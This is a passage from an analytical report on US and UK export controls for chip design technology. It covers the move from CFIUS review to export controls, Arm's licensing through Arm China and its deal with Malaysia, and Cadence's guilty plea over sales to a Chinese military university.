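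Padilla wanted the government to update its export control lists instead. The government could already put a new technology under temporary control on its own authority while it sought agreement from allies, but he reported in his written answers that officials had used this procedure for only four categories of item since 2012. The Pentagon had not updated its list of militarily critical technologies since 2011. His evidence suggests that the government had the powers it needed but seldom used them.

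Cornyn invited senators to judge the opponents' credibility by asking about their dealings in China. IBM had an interest in the outcome, given its licences to PowerCore, Teamsun and Inspur. General Electric also argued against duplicating export controls, according to a press report on the website of the Coalition for a Prosperous America. The objection about workload could still be valid despite the companies' interests. When Congress passed the final Act, it noted that CFIUS's caseload had grown by 55% from 2011 to 2016, while its staff had grown by only 11%.

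### How Congress moved the matter to export controls

In May 2018 the Banking Committee's chairman, Mike Crapo, and its senior Democrat, Sherrod Brown, replaced the clause. Crapo (2018) said in *Crapo Statement at Markup of the "Foreign Investment Risk Review Act"* that export officials would decide whether companies could transfer critical technology or know-how, "including by joint venture". CFIUS would concentrate on investment. The software industry's trade group, BSA (2018), welcomed the change the same day.

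The U.S. Congress' *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* (2018) does not include the clause on intellectual property and support in its list of deals that CFIUS may review. The Act does let CFIUS review a foreign investment of any size in a company that designs critical technologies, if the investor gains access to important unpublished technical information. The Act defines this information to include the processes, techniques and methods needed to design those technologies.

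CFIUS can review a Chinese company's purchase of 1% of an American chip designer if the stake comes with the right to see design documents. It normally cannot review a deal in which the company buys no shares but pays to license the documents and be taught by the people who wrote them, even though the company may well learn more that way.

A section of the Export Control Reform Act, which became law with FIRRMA on 13 August 2018, replaced the clause. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) explains that the section requires the Commerce Department to lead a regular search for "emerging" and "foundational" technologies essential to national security, and to control their export. At a minimum, companies must obtain a licence to send these technologies to countries under an American arms embargo, including China, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

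That section retains some traces of the original clause. When a joint venture or similar partnership applies for a licence, officials may ask who owns significant stakes in the foreign participants, according to FindLaw. The department also need not require a licence when a company sells or licenses a finished item with technology that it generally gives to customers. This exception is similar to the exemption for ordinary customers but more clearly worded. A standard processor licence would probably qualify, but documents written for one customer would not.

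Under the new approach, controls can come too late because officials must identify a technology before they can control it. The Commerce Department did not introduce its main controls on AI chips until October 2022, more than four years after the Act, although Padilla had argued that officials could act quickly. A customer that signed a licence in 2019 could have completed two years of training before those controls existed.

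### What American export law covers in 2026

The Commerce Department's rules now cover both advanced AI chips and the technology for developing or producing them. An American company needs a licence to send a Chinese customer the source design of a GPU above the performance limits, or to teach the customer's engineers how to exceed those limits. The department has changed the limits and its licensing policy several times, so a company must check both before each deal.

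As in Britain, the export control may not cover general lessons on testing. An American company can send much of the technology for less powerful GPUs to China without a licence, unless the customer is on the Entity List or the company knows of a forbidden use. One rule requires a licence for many less sensitive items if they are for Chinese military use. Padilla signed the original version of that rule in 2007, when he was a Commerce Department official.

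The United States has a deemed-export rule, which Britain lacks. Under this rule, an American company that needs a licence to send a technology to China generally also needs one to show it to a Chinese engineer in California, unless the engineer is a permanent resident.

But when the department revised its AI-chip controls in October 2023, it excluded deemed exports from that licence requirement, presumably so that American chip companies would not have to apply for permission to employ their own Chinese engineers. Unless another control applies, a company can therefore teach a Chinese employee in California about a design that it could not email to Shanghai. The exclusion does not cover sending the design to China, which is an ordinary export.

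Other rules restrict what "US persons" may do even when they use no American technology. The term includes citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, as well as American companies. Since October 2022 they have needed permission to give certain kinds of help to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. They also need permission to support weapons of mass destruction or the military intelligence services of China and some other countries.

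These limits have little effect on chip design. An American architect who joins a Chinese GPU company that owns no factory is mostly outside the rule on chip production. The architect may use general skill but may not bring an American employer's controlled technology. This is an important limit on what export law can achieve, because Moore Threads and Biren both recruited people who had worked at American chip companies.

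### Does a plain licence count as outbound investment?

The United States has also begun to control American investment in Chinese technology companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), the Treasury's programme took effect on 2 January 2025 and focuses on investments likely to bring a Chinese company "both capital and intangible benefits", such as advice and contacts. Americans may not invest in Chinese companies that design the most powerful AI chips, and must notify the Treasury when they invest in other Chinese chip designers.

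A licence with training gives the Chinese customer many intangible benefits but no capital, since the customer pays the American licensor. According to the Congressional Research Service, the covered transactions include buying shares, some kinds of lending, setting up operations in China and entering a joint venture. A plain licence is none of these. In its first notice about the programme, in August 2023, the Treasury also listed intellectual property licensing among the activities it did not intend to cover.

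A royalty on each chip does not change this, because it gives the licensor no ownership stake in the customer. Payment in shares would change it, as would a warrant, which is a right to buy shares later. Lawyers might disagree about whether a long development project with joint management and shared profits is a joint venture.

Congress wrote the programme into law in the COINS Act, part of the defence law for 2026. The Act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the countries covered, according to the law firm Pillsbury. It also covers joint ventures with a covered foreign company "wherever that joint venture is located", as Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for US Outbound Investment Regime* notes. But Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* concludes that the Act largely keeps the existing types of transaction and leaves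 the details to the Treasury. There is therefore little reason to expect the new regulations to cover plain licences.

The table compares the 2017 clause with current law for an American company that designs at least one critical technology and a Chinese partner that designs chips. Export controls also apply in every row if the technology is listed.

| Deal | 2017 clause | CFIUS today | Outbound investment rules |
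|---|---|---|---|
| Standard licence with the usual support | Probably exempt | No | No |
| Architectural licence with training, paid in cash | Probably covered | No | No |
| The same licence, paid partly in the customer's shares | Probably covered | No | Yes |
| Joint venture in China, like AMD's | Covered | Usually not | Yes |
| Chinese company buys a small stake and gains access to design secrets | Covered by another clause | Yes | No |

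The second row describes the kind of deal that Imagination allegedly made. An American company could probably make such a deal today without anyone's permission if the technology was below the export thresholds and the customer was not on the Entity List.

### When American rules reach a foreign design

American export rules can also apply to a foreign company's design, for instance if it contains enough American technology. A foreign technology package going to China generally comes under the rules if more than 25% of its value is American technology that would itself need a licence. If a British licensor sells a package worth $5 million and $1 million of it is such technology, the share is 20% and the package is outside the rules. At $1.5 million the share is 30%, and the licensor needs to check whether the whole package requires an American licence. A company that relies on this calculation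 for technology must first report it to the Commerce Department.

The second way is through the tools, and it matters more for chips because designers almost everywhere use American software. The foreign direct product rules, which restrict foundries abroad, can also require an American licence to send China the technology for an advanced AI chip if that technology is the direct product of certain American software or technology. The rules can even apply when a Chinese company sends its own layout for such a chip to a foreign foundry for manufacture. For some companies on the Entity List, including Biren and Moore Threads, the rules also cover less powerful designs.

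A direct product is the immediate result of using the software or technology. A chip layout clearly qualifies, because software generates it from the source design. The source design is a less clear case, because engineers write it by hand and use the software mainly to test it. A lesson is even harder to describe as a product of software.

Imagination would probably need American permission to send Moore Threads a layout produced with American tools, and might need it to send new source code. But American law would probably not apply if one of its British engineers explained to Moore Threads how Imagination tests a cache, unless the explanation drew on enough controlled American technology.

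## Arm's licences in China and Malaysia

Arm sells Chinese customers both finished processor cores and the right to design new ones, and export controls affect the two differently. In 2025 Arm also agreed to train 10,000 engineers for the Malaysian government, many times the number Imagination could have taught at its three Chinese customers.

### Finished cores and the right to design one

A core is the part of a processor that carries out instructions. A customer can license a single Arm core for a fixed fee or pay an annual fee for a package of designs. The Total Access package can include Arm's newest cores. Flexible Access excludes them, but lets the customer experiment freely with the designs and pay for each one only when sending a chip to be manufactured. Under all of these licences, the customer receives a core that Arm's engineers have already designed and verified.

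Arm's architecture licence covers only the instruction set. The customer gets the specification and tests that check whether the core it designs complies. The tests do not show engineers how to make a core fast, and they are far from enough to find every bug in a new design. Anyone can download most of the specification from Arm's website. An architecture licensee therefore pays mainly for the right to sell a compatible processor.

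In its annual report for the year to March 2026, Arm (2026) calls designing an optimised core "very costly and time consuming", and notes that many architecture licensees also license its finished cores. Arm needs two to three years to design a core, and its customers need another two to three to develop a chip. However, a customer that designs its own processors pays Arm less in fees.

Arm's ordinary support is more limited than the lessons that Imagination's former employees described. Its licences generally come with help by telephone or email. Arm also sells training on its products and how to write software for them.

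### Terms revealed by the Qualcomm lawsuit

Arm keeps its architecture licences confidential, but a dispute with the American chip company Qualcomm has made some of the terms public. The dispute concerned Nuvia, a start-up that former Apple engineers founded in 2019. According to Android Authority, Nuvia took two licences from Arm that year, which allowed it to design custom cores and modify certain finished ones. Qualcomm, which had its own architecture licence, bought Nuvia in 2021.

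Arm (2022) said that Qualcomm had tried to transfer Nuvia's licences without Arm's consent, which Arm's agreements require as "a standard restriction". Arm ended the licences in March 2022. It sued that August, demanding that Qualcomm destroy certain Nuvia designs, although Arm's own engineers had not designed those circuits.

Arm's claim has failed so far. After a five-day trial in Delaware in December 2024, the jury decided that Qualcomm had not broken Nuvia's licence and that Qualcomm's own licence covered the disputed technology, but could not agree on whether Nuvia had broken its licence. In September 2025 the judge ruled that Nuvia had not (Noreika, 2025). Qualcomm (2025) said the ruling upheld the jury's verdicts. Arm has appealed. A buyer without its own architecture licence would have been in a weaker position.

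Arm also has leverage because it checks that its licensees' cores comply with its instruction set. SemiAnalysis' *Arm's Nuclear Option* reported that Arm denied having any duty to check the technology Qualcomm got from Nuvia. Qualcomm later brought its own case, alleging that Arm had failed to deliver things it owed under Qualcomm's licence. Arm expected a trial in the last quarter of 2026. Withholding approval can hurt a company that sells phone chips worldwide but matters less to one whose main customer is its own government.

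Arm's licence terms also differ between customers. According to SemiAnalysis' *Is Arm Desperate?*, heavily redacted court papers suggest that Nuvia could license its custom cores to other companies and Qualcomm could not. In China, a right like Nuvia's could let one capable licensee supply cores to many weaker companies.

### What Huawei and Phytium could keep

Huawei used both kinds of licence. Its phone chips contained Arm's finished cores, but Huawei designed its own cores for the Kunpeng 920 server chip of January 2019. Those cores used Armv8, the eighth version of Arm's instruction set, and Huawei described its licence to that version as permanent. When the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, Arm suspended its dealings with the company. In October Arm concluded that Armv8 and the next version were of British origin, so it could still supply them to Huawei.

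The table shows what each kind of customer would normally keep if Arm stopped supplying it but did not end its licence.

| | Finished core | Architecture licence |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips | Can usually go on making them | Can go on making them |
| New chips | Can use the old core, if the licence still allows new chip designs | Can contain new cores of the customer's own |
| Bugs in the core | Must work around them without Arm's help | Its own engineers can fix them |
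| Later versions of the instruction set | No | No |

Huawei's later products fit the right-hand column. In August 2023 it released a phone with the Kirin 9000S chip, whose larger cores Huawei designed itself. In September 2025 it announced the Kunpeng 950, a server chip with up to 192 cores. Losing its foundry did Huawei more damage. After American rules cut it off from TSMC in 2020, Huawei released no new high-end phone chip for nearly three years, until the Chinese foundry SMIC could make one.

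Phytium, in Tianjin, grew out of research at China's National University of Defense Technology and designs its own Armv8 cores. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in April 2021, saying that it helped build supercomputers for the Chinese military. Phytium, which had also relied on American design software, including Cadence's, lost access to TSMC. It has still released another server processor since, the S5000C.

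Phytium's engineers could design a core before the listing, so stopping Arm's deliveries could not take that ability away. It could only keep the company on an older instruction set, without the AI and security features added in later versions. That handicap grows slowly, because Armv8 is in billions of devices and software companies will support it for years.

Arm acknowledges that some of its customers are on the Entity List, and their listing limits what it can deliver to them. Ending their licences would be a stronger step, but an American listing is not in itself a breach of contract by the customer. Even if Arm had grounds to end a licence, it would need a court to enforce the termination. An American judge did not order the destruction of Nuvia's designs, and a Chinese judge would be much less likely to order the destruction of processors that the Chinese state buys.

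### The Neoverse cores that Alibaba could not buy

In December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm would not sell its Neoverse V cores to Alibaba, the Chinese internet company. According to a Reuters report carried by Rappler, Arm had concluded that the American and British governments would not approve the export. It was the first known case of Arm withholding its most advanced designs from China. Because Arm acted on its own prediction, the decision is weaker evidence of government policy than a formal refusal would be.

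Neoverse is Arm's range for data centres. Clarke's *ARM declines to license Neoverse V series to Alibaba* explains that the V series is for performance, the N series for energy efficiency and the E series for throughput. According to Silicon UK's *ARM Refuses To Sell Advanced Chip Designs To Alibaba*, the V series was reportedly too fast under the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries agree on which civilian technologies with military uses to control.

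Arm has since confirmed to investors that the V series meets or exceeds American and British thresholds, without giving a figure. The most likely threshold is in 3E002, the control-list entry on processor cores. It applies to a core that can produce more than four results per clock cycle when calculating with 64-bit fractional numbers.

The cores do these calculations in vector units, which apply one instruction to several numbers at once. A 128-bit unit can hold two 64-bit numbers, and a 256-bit unit can hold four.

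| Core | Vector units | 64-bit results per cycle | More than four? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Neoverse N2 | Two of 128 bits | 2 × 2 = 4 | No |
| Neoverse V1 | Two of 256 bits | 2 × 4 = 8 | Yes |
| Neoverse V2 | Four of 128 bits | 4 × 2 = 8 | Yes |

This counts a combined multiplication and addition as one result. Counting it as two would put the N2 over the limit as well, yet Alibaba had already presented a server chip with 128 N2 cores in 2021. Tom's Hardware's *China's Access to Arm's Advanced Chip Designs Limited by U.S. Export Controls* also mentions the US rules of October 2022, so Arm may have had more than one reason to expect a refusal.

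An instruction set has no comparable speed. Engineers determine the number of results per cycle when they design a core, by choosing how many units to build and how wide to make them. The specification does not include those choices. Arm's newer vector instructions leave the width open, so the same program can run on hardware with vectors from 128 to 2,048 bits wide. Export controls also generally exempt published information, and most of Arm's specification is published.

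A Chinese company with an architecture licence could therefore design a core as fast as the V1 without importing anything controlled from Arm, while a company that depended on Arm's engineers could not get one. The control still makes some sense, because designing such a core takes years and a strong team, and customers cannot avoid that work by getting a finished design from Arm.

The control was still mild. Arm says it has met demand in China with cores below the thresholds, and that the restrictions have not had a material effect on its business. For work that divides easily among many cores, a chip designer can make up some of the lost performance by using more of the slower ones. Alibaba also had its own chip unit, T-Head, which already designed cores for the open RISC-V instruction set and announced one for servers in 2025.

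### Arm China

Most Chinese companies that want an Arm core must license it from Arm China, a separate company that Arm does not control. SoftBank, the Japanese group that owns most of Arm, controls a holding company that owns about 48% of Arm China. Chinese investors own the rest, led by the investment firm HOPU with about 35%. Arm has a 10% non-voting interest in SoftBank's holding company, giving it an indirect stake of about 4.8% in Arm China. Arm China nevertheless provided 16% of Arm's revenue in the year to March 2026.

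Arm's annual report sets out the main terms between Arm and Arm China. Arm China is the exclusive distributor of Arm's designs to Chinese customers until at least April 2048. It may set its own prices but must use Arm's model licence terms unless Arm agrees to a change. It also needs Arm's consent to grant an architecture licence. It may develop some products of its own, but not processor cores.

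The consent rule lets Arm decide which new Chinese customers may design their own cores. The ban on developing cores stops Arm China from using its access to Arm's designs to become a direct rival. But the ban applies to the company, and an engineer can learn a good deal at Arm China before taking a job elsewhere. Imagination's contracts might contain limits similar to Arm's, but they are not public.

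Arm has also had trouble enforcing its rights. Arm China's board voted in 2020 to remove its chief executive, Allen Wu, but he kept control for almost two years, largely because he held the company's official seal. Wu and companies he controls have since brought several lawsuits over how Arm China is run. Arm says it has had difficulty getting accurate information from Arm China and using its right to audit the company. It believes the causes have been resolved but does not guarantee that the problem won't recur.

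Arm can check Arm China's royalties more easily than its security. Arm China holds important Arm designs and customer data on its own computer systems, and apart from the audits, Arm has little ability to monitor how it protects them. Arm has no right to a seat on Arm China's board, although Arm's chief commercial officer sits there as SoftBank's appointee.

This arrangement also makes it harder to know who uses the designs. Sending a controlled core to Arm China is an export, so Arm needs an export licence even when it uses its distributor. But if a core is below the thresholds, Arm China can pass it to a customer in Shanghai without anything leaving Britain. Arm China deals with the customer, and Arm may know little about that customer's own buyers. If one of those buyers worked for the Chinese army, Arm would probably have to rely on Arm China to find out and report it.

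### Malaysia's ten-year agreement

In March 2025 the Malaysian government agreed to pay Arm a reported $250 million over ten years for designs and training. Malaysia has about 13% of the world market for testing and packaging chips, but designs few of its own, according to Fortune (2025). Rafizi Ramli, then the economy minister, told The Japan Times (2025) that the country had "always wanted to move from the back-end" to the front end, meaning design.

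The agreement gives Malaysia seven of Arm's compute subsystems and related designs, according to McKay's *Malaysia Strikes $250M Deal with Arm to Jumpstart AI Chip Industry*. A compute subsystem is a set of processor cores, matching caches and other blocks, such as a GPU or an AI accelerator, that Arm has already connected and verified. The 10,000 engineers are to learn to use the subsystems and the Flexible Access designs, according to eeNews Europe's *Malaysia taps ARM for $250m chip boost* (2025).

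This is mostly training in how to use Arm's designs. An engineer can learn to choose a subsystem, connect it to memory, add a block for a particular task and prepare the chip for manufacture. These skills are valuable and could sustain a new design company, but they are much narrower than the knowledge Imagination allegedly passed on.

Verdict reports that Malaysia hopes to produce its own GPUs within five to ten years. A Malaysian company could soon sell a chip containing an Arm GPU, but to design the GPU itself, it would need experienced architects and a large verification team. The reported training would supply neither.

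Selected Malaysian companies will get what Verdict calls privileged access to Arm's technology. Neither side has published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell how the government chooses the companies, whether they may have foreign owners, or what the terms are on military use and onward transfer. Arm usually requires its consent before a customer transfers a licence and generally may audit the customer's records, but a government paying for many companies at once may have negotiated different terms.

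### Progress by late 2026

Signs of progress are limited. Arm was supposed to open its first office in South-East Asia as part of the deal. Its annual report lists leased premises in 16 countries and territories, but none in Malaysia. However, Arm had signed seven leases that had not yet begun, and a new team might work from borrowed space. Rafizi, the agreement's most prominent supporter, left the government in June 2025.

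At an even pace, the programme would have trained about 1,750 engineers by December 2026, 21 months into its ten years, though this is a benchmark rather than an actual count. The programme could meet its target with a large number of short courses that produce few chip designers, so the number of trainees who go on to work on a finished chip would be a better measure.

It is too early to expect such a chip. Arm estimates that the work takes two to three years, so a company that started in the spring of 2025 would finish between 2027 and 2028. The Malaysian company SkyeChip presented an AI processor in August 2025, but the programme cannot have contributed much to it because the agreement was only five months old.

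### The case for the programme

Packaging other companies' chips earns less than designing chips, and the designer decides where its chips are made. But a start-up has to pay for design tools, engineers and licences before it has anything to sell. If the state pays for the designs, more companies can afford to try developing a chip. Subsystems that Arm has already verified also reduce the chance that a small team spends its money on a chip that does not work.

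The programme fits Malaysia's semiconductor strategy of May 2024, which aims to train 60,000 engineers and create at least ten companies in chip design and advanced packaging. Arm's trainees would make up a sixth of those engineers. The $250 million, which also pays for the designs, comes to $25,000 per trainee, a reasonable price if many of them find design jobs.

Arm benefits as well, because it normally collects a royalty on each chip sold. Its finance chief, Jason Child, said on an earnings call that the agreement helped to diversify the company's customers (Arm, 2025). These benefits give Arm a commercial reason to train engineers well, since those who know how to use its subsystems will tend to choose them again. If engineers learned to design a rival core instead, they might stop paying Arm.

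The revenue forecast is much less convincing. McKay reports that the government hopes for up to ten chip companies with combined sales of as much as $20 billion a year. That would be $2 billion each, roughly Hygon's revenue in 2025. Hygon needed nine years, AMD's engineers and a home market that favours Chinese suppliers to reach that level. Malaysia could get good value from the agreement even if its companies achieved only a tenth of the forecast sales.

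### How designs or skills could reach China

The worry about diversion comes mainly from American officials' suspicion that companies have used Malaysia to send restricted Nvidia processors to China. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or tranship powerful American AI chips. The rule does not cover Arm designs or chips that Malaysian companies develop from them, although Malaysia's general law on strategic goods might.

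Arm has told investors that it may need export licences to send some processors to countries that the United States suspects of supplying China. If one of Malaysia's seven subsystems contains Neoverse V cores, a leak would give a Chinese company the design that Alibaba could not buy. If all seven are below the thresholds, a leak would matter much less, because Chinese companies can license similar products from Arm China.

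The transfer of skills is a smaller concern than the transfer of design files. China already has many engineers who can build a chip around an Arm core, so it would gain little by recruiting Malaysians trained to do the same. Malaysia would lose more than China gained, since it paid for the training. Higher wages in Singapore are probably a greater threat to the programme than Chinese recruiters.

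Chinese companies might also join the programme openly through Malaysian subsidiaries. Arm has a commercial reason to check for them, because its contract with its distributor, Arm China, counts companies under Chinese control as Chinese customers. Licensing a Chinese-owned firm in Penang could therefore cause a dispute with Arm China. But an ownership check when a company joins would not reveal a later sale of its shares, or a contract to design chips for someone in China.

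After a similar partnership with Indonesia's sovereign investment fund, Arm warned investors that deals with governments could make its designs harder to protect and its contracts harder to enforce. Arm usually delivers its designs as source code and has few technical means of stopping an unauthorised company from using them. If a copy turned up in China, Arm might recognise the design but be unable to tell which customer had leaked it. Malaysia could make leaks easier to trace by letting companies work on the designs only on computers it controls and recording who opens each file.

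## Cadence's sales to a Chinese military university

In July 2025 the American company Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break export controls. It had supplied chip design tools to China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha and to Phytium, a company that grew out of the university's research and designs Arm-based processors. Prosecutors published messages in which Cadence's staff discussed their dealings with Chinese customers, whereas Imagination's dealings with its own Chinese customers are mostly secret.

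### What Cadence sells

Cadence Design Systems sells software that engineers use to design a chip, test it and prepare it for manufacture, according to its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). It also sells large machines that imitate a chip before it is made, which makes testing a big processor much faster than with software alone, which can take weeks or months. Cadence's third product is ready-made design blocks that customers build into their own chips.

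An architectural licence covers a particular processor or instruction set, whereas Cadence's software and machines work with any design. The customer needs its own architects to create the design, so the tools are far more useful to a strong team than to a weak one. The design blocks are closer to a standard licence, since the customer typically uses them unchanged.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, Cadence also invited this customer's engineers to training in France and Israel, sent technicians to their site and promised strong support for a project at 7 nanometres, an advanced manufacturing process at the time. Such help teaches engineers to use the tools well. That skill is narrower than designing a processor, but it includes much of the practical work of verification.

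### The customer and what it received

The Commerce Department put NUDT on the Entity List on 18 February 2015. The university reports to China's Central Military Commission and had used American processors in its TianHe supercomputers, which officials believed were used to simulate nuclear explosions.

Cadence's records listed the customer as the Central South CAD Center (CSCC), not the university. CSCC had bought from Cadence's Chinese subsidiary since at least 2002. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), Cadence accepts that CSCC was an alias for NUDT and that Cadence made at least 56 illegal exports to CSCC between 2015 and September 2020.

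| Items | Transactions | Value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hardware sold | 10 | $22.0 million |
| Hardware lent, with some software | 22 | $9.9 million |
| Design blocks | 7 | $10.8 million |
| Software sold | 17 | $2.6 million |

The total was $45.3 million, and hardware made up about 70% of it. One of the seven design-block transactions was only an attempt.

These items had some of the least restrictive export control classifications, and an ordinary Chinese chip company could generally have bought them without a licence. The exports were illegal because of who received them, so the control depended almost entirely on Cadence knowing its customer.

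### Warning signs

Checking customers' names against the Entity List would not have flagged CSCC before June 2022, when the Commerce Department added that name. But several departments at Cadence had information linking CSCC to the university.

| Warning sign | Who could see it | A check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's street address did not exist and closely resembled one on the university's campus | Anyone using the customer database | Confirm the address independently |
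| Contacts used the university's email addresses | Sales and support staff | Search contact records for listed organisations |
| Cadence hardware stood on the campus | Technicians | Compare installation sites with purchase orders |
| Training invitations named the university | Sales staff | Compare invitations with the customer's name |
| Credit agencies had no record of the customer | Finance staff | Stop sales until it proves its identity |
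| Managers knew it designed chips for TianHe | Senior sales managers | Read why the university was on the Entity List |

The credit check alone should have made Cadence suspicious of CSCC. In April 2020, a credit manager reported that there was "literally nothing" about the company in English, and a colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. Cadence had been reviewing CSCC's credit since 2011 without ever receiving its accounts. A finance vice-president suggested relying on its payment history instead, and Cadence exported another $15.6 million of goods. The finance staff were checking whether CSCC would pay, and they treated the lack of public information about it as a credit problem.

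Cadence's one precaution was to ask CSCC in January 2019 for a letter confirming that no prohibited user was involved. Such a letter was only as reliable as CSCC, whose identity Cadence had not established. According to the bureau's schedule of violations, about $30.8 million of the exports, or 68% of the total, took place after that month.

Until the end of 2019, Cadence had only one export control officer. On the day the university was added to the list, the officer emailed staff that sales to it would need a licence. The officer also trained the salespeople responsible for CSCC to report customers with military links. The training achieved little because the people best able to report CSCC's military links were the ones selling to it.

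Cadence discovered the link in 2020, when the Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese military users and Cadence's compliance staff reviewed their Chinese customers. They found no public record of CSCC, but they found the university's email addresses and records of the campus installations in Cadence's own files. Cadence ended the relationship on about 10 September. The review required no inspection in China, and Cadence could have done most of it in 2015.

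### Where responsibility lay

Some employees of the Chinese subsidiary knew who the customer was and kept it from the compliance staff. They had a financial reason to do so. In 2020, commissions that may have come from CSCC made up almost half of one salesperson's pay. The share was less than 1.5% for that salesperson's managers, so money explains their conduct less well.

The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) described the case as local employees rerouting sales to a listed customer. That is accurate for the start of the scheme but understates the role of senior executives. In June 2017, the vice-president for Asia and the Pacific told a more senior executive that CSCC was the "design arm" of TianHe's maker. The executive replied, "Let's sign them up." Neither executive mentioned the university in this exchange, but TianHe was the published reason for the university's listing.

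A company cannot legally avoid responsibility by keeping what it knows in separate departments. Under American export rules, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and officials may infer that awareness from a person's decision to ignore known facts. Cadence also accepted responsibility for the actions of its employees and its subsidiary.

### The transfer to Phytium

Headquarters was more directly responsible for the later transfer of CSCC's contracts to Phytium. After Cadence cut off CSCC, the head of CSCC complained to a senior executive that other American companies were still supplying it, and added that CSCC was "effectively" Phytium. Cadence then agreed to assign the contracts to Phytium, which paid nothing for them.

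Cadence confirmed that Phytium was a legally separate company and not yet on the Entity List, and obtained addresses unconnected with the university. Phytium also signed an assurance that its products would not support military items and that it would prevent listed organisations from accessing Cadence's tools.

These checks did not address the main legal problem. American rules forbid a company from transferring an item that it knows was exported illegally. Cadence knew this about the software and design blocks, so Phytium's promises could not make the transfer lawful.

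The checks were also poor evidence that the two customers were independent. A deputy general counsel wrote in November 2020 that Cadence knew they were "related", and another employee called them "the same customer". The customers shared staff, which a search of company registers might not reveal.

Cadence transferred software and design blocks until about 1 February 2021. It received a subpoena from the Commerce Department that month and stopped dealing with Phytium on 31 March, before moving any of the hardware. The department put Phytium on the Entity List eight days later.

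### How the penalty came to $140.6 million

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* reports criminal penalties of nearly $118 million and a civil penalty of more than $95 million from the Commerce Department. The two add up to far more than the $140 million in the title because each department gave credit for money paid to the other.

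The criminal fine was $72.5 million. Prosecutors started from the legal maximum of twice the $45.3 million gain and took off 20% because Cadence had co-operated and improved its controls. Cadence also had to forfeit the gain itself. After the credits, it owed the rest of the criminal fine, the forfeiture and half of the civil penalty:

$47.656 million + $45.305 million + $47.656 million = $140.617 million.

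Cadence paid this in 2025, according to its note on *Commitments and Contingencies*. The plea agreement, which needed a judge's approval, also provides for three years' probation with annual compliance reports. The Commerce Department ordered two audits, with reports due in March 2027 and March 2028. Cadence did not have to accept an independent monitor, and the agreement does not protect any individual from prosecution.

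### What a penalty can and cannot repair

The penalty was severe for the offence, at about three times the value of the exports. It removed the profit and gave other suppliers a reason to examine their customers. But it was small for a company of Cadence's size, at less than 0.2% of the roughly $84 billion that outside investors' shares were worth in June 2025.

Such a penalty deters a company only if the company thinks it is likely enough to be caught. A company that kept all $45.3 million in sales as profit would break even if it expected a 32% chance of paying $140.6 million (45.3 ÷ 140.6). Profits are lower than sales, so a smaller chance should be enough to deter it. The government can also take away a company's right to export, which would deter a global supplier much more than the fine. These penalties do little to deter a salesperson who earns the commission now and may have left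 before the company pays.

Cadence hired more compliance staff and began checking its databases and customers more thoroughly, which is probably the most useful result. It started making these changes in 2020, before the subpoena, so the penalty was not their only cause.

What the university and Phytium gained is much harder to undo, and the difficulty varies by product. Design software needs a digital key, and a supplier can refuse to issue new keys. Cadence's systems mistakenly let three other listed companies, including Huawei and the foundry SMIC, download software, but most of the downloads were unusable because Cadence had not sent the keys. Hardware needs repairs, which a supplier can withhold. A supplier has no such control over a design block once the customer has the files.

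In November 2020 a Cadence sales director warned colleagues that the customer's projects were using all the machines Cadence had lent it, and that removing them without a replacement would be "very difficult".

The plea came nearly five years after the last export to CSCC. That was long enough for engineers to finish a processor, and Phytium did release a new one after its listing. The Commerce Department's order cites a report that Phytium used American tools to design chips for a military supercomputer that models hypersonic flight. A fine cannot undo those designs or what the engineers learned by making them. The same would be true of the lessons from Imagination's training, which engineers could use afterwards without licence keys or repairs.

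### Checking end use inside China

In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences for Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Exporters had to identify the final users, restrict resale and prevent outsiders from using the chips remotely. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a paper by Tang and Tran (2026) for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, says that verifying end use in China would be "structurally very difficult". Buyers can redirect chips after import and use shell companies to hide who benefits. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which encourages civilian companies and the armed forces to share technology, also makes it harder for inspectors to tell civilian users from military ones.

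The paper draws on expert discussions and reported cases and does not measure how often checks fail, but the Cadence investigation supports its conclusion. Cadence gave investigators records it had collected outside China, but lost some credit because it did not obtain certain messages or arrange interviews with employees in China. If a parent company struggles to get evidence from its own subsidiary's staff, an outside licensor will struggle more to get it from a customer. American officials need the Chinese government's co-operation to inspect a site there.

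Location-tracking technology may help monitor finished chips. Nvidia has developed software that can report which country some of its newest chips are in, and early versions of such systems are accurate to within a few hundred miles. Tang and Tran suggest using these systems to decide which cases to investigate. They could show that a chip had moved from Malaysia to China, but not whether it was in a university laboratory or at a nearby company. They also cannot locate copied source designs.

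Recent enforcement has been somewhat faster but still comes after the goods have moved. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported that a contractor linked to the server maker Super Micro pleaded guilty in October 2026 to charges including conspiracy to violate export controls. Prosecutors allege a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. According to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), the alleged scheme began around October 2023 and prosecutors brought charges in March 2026.

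### Ownership checks, audits or refusal

A supplier can check a customer's ownership at little cost before delivering anything. CSCC would have failed such a check, since nobody could find evidence that it existed as a company. Phytium passed a basic check of its legal identity. A better check would also cover who works for the customer, where its engineers are based and whose projects they work on.

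In its inventory audit for 2020, Cadence sent the forms for CSCC and Phytium to the same contact, a professor at the university. The employee who sent them noticed that the customers were the same, but the transfers continued. An auditor needs the authority to suspend an account, and should not depend on the customer or its salesperson for answers.

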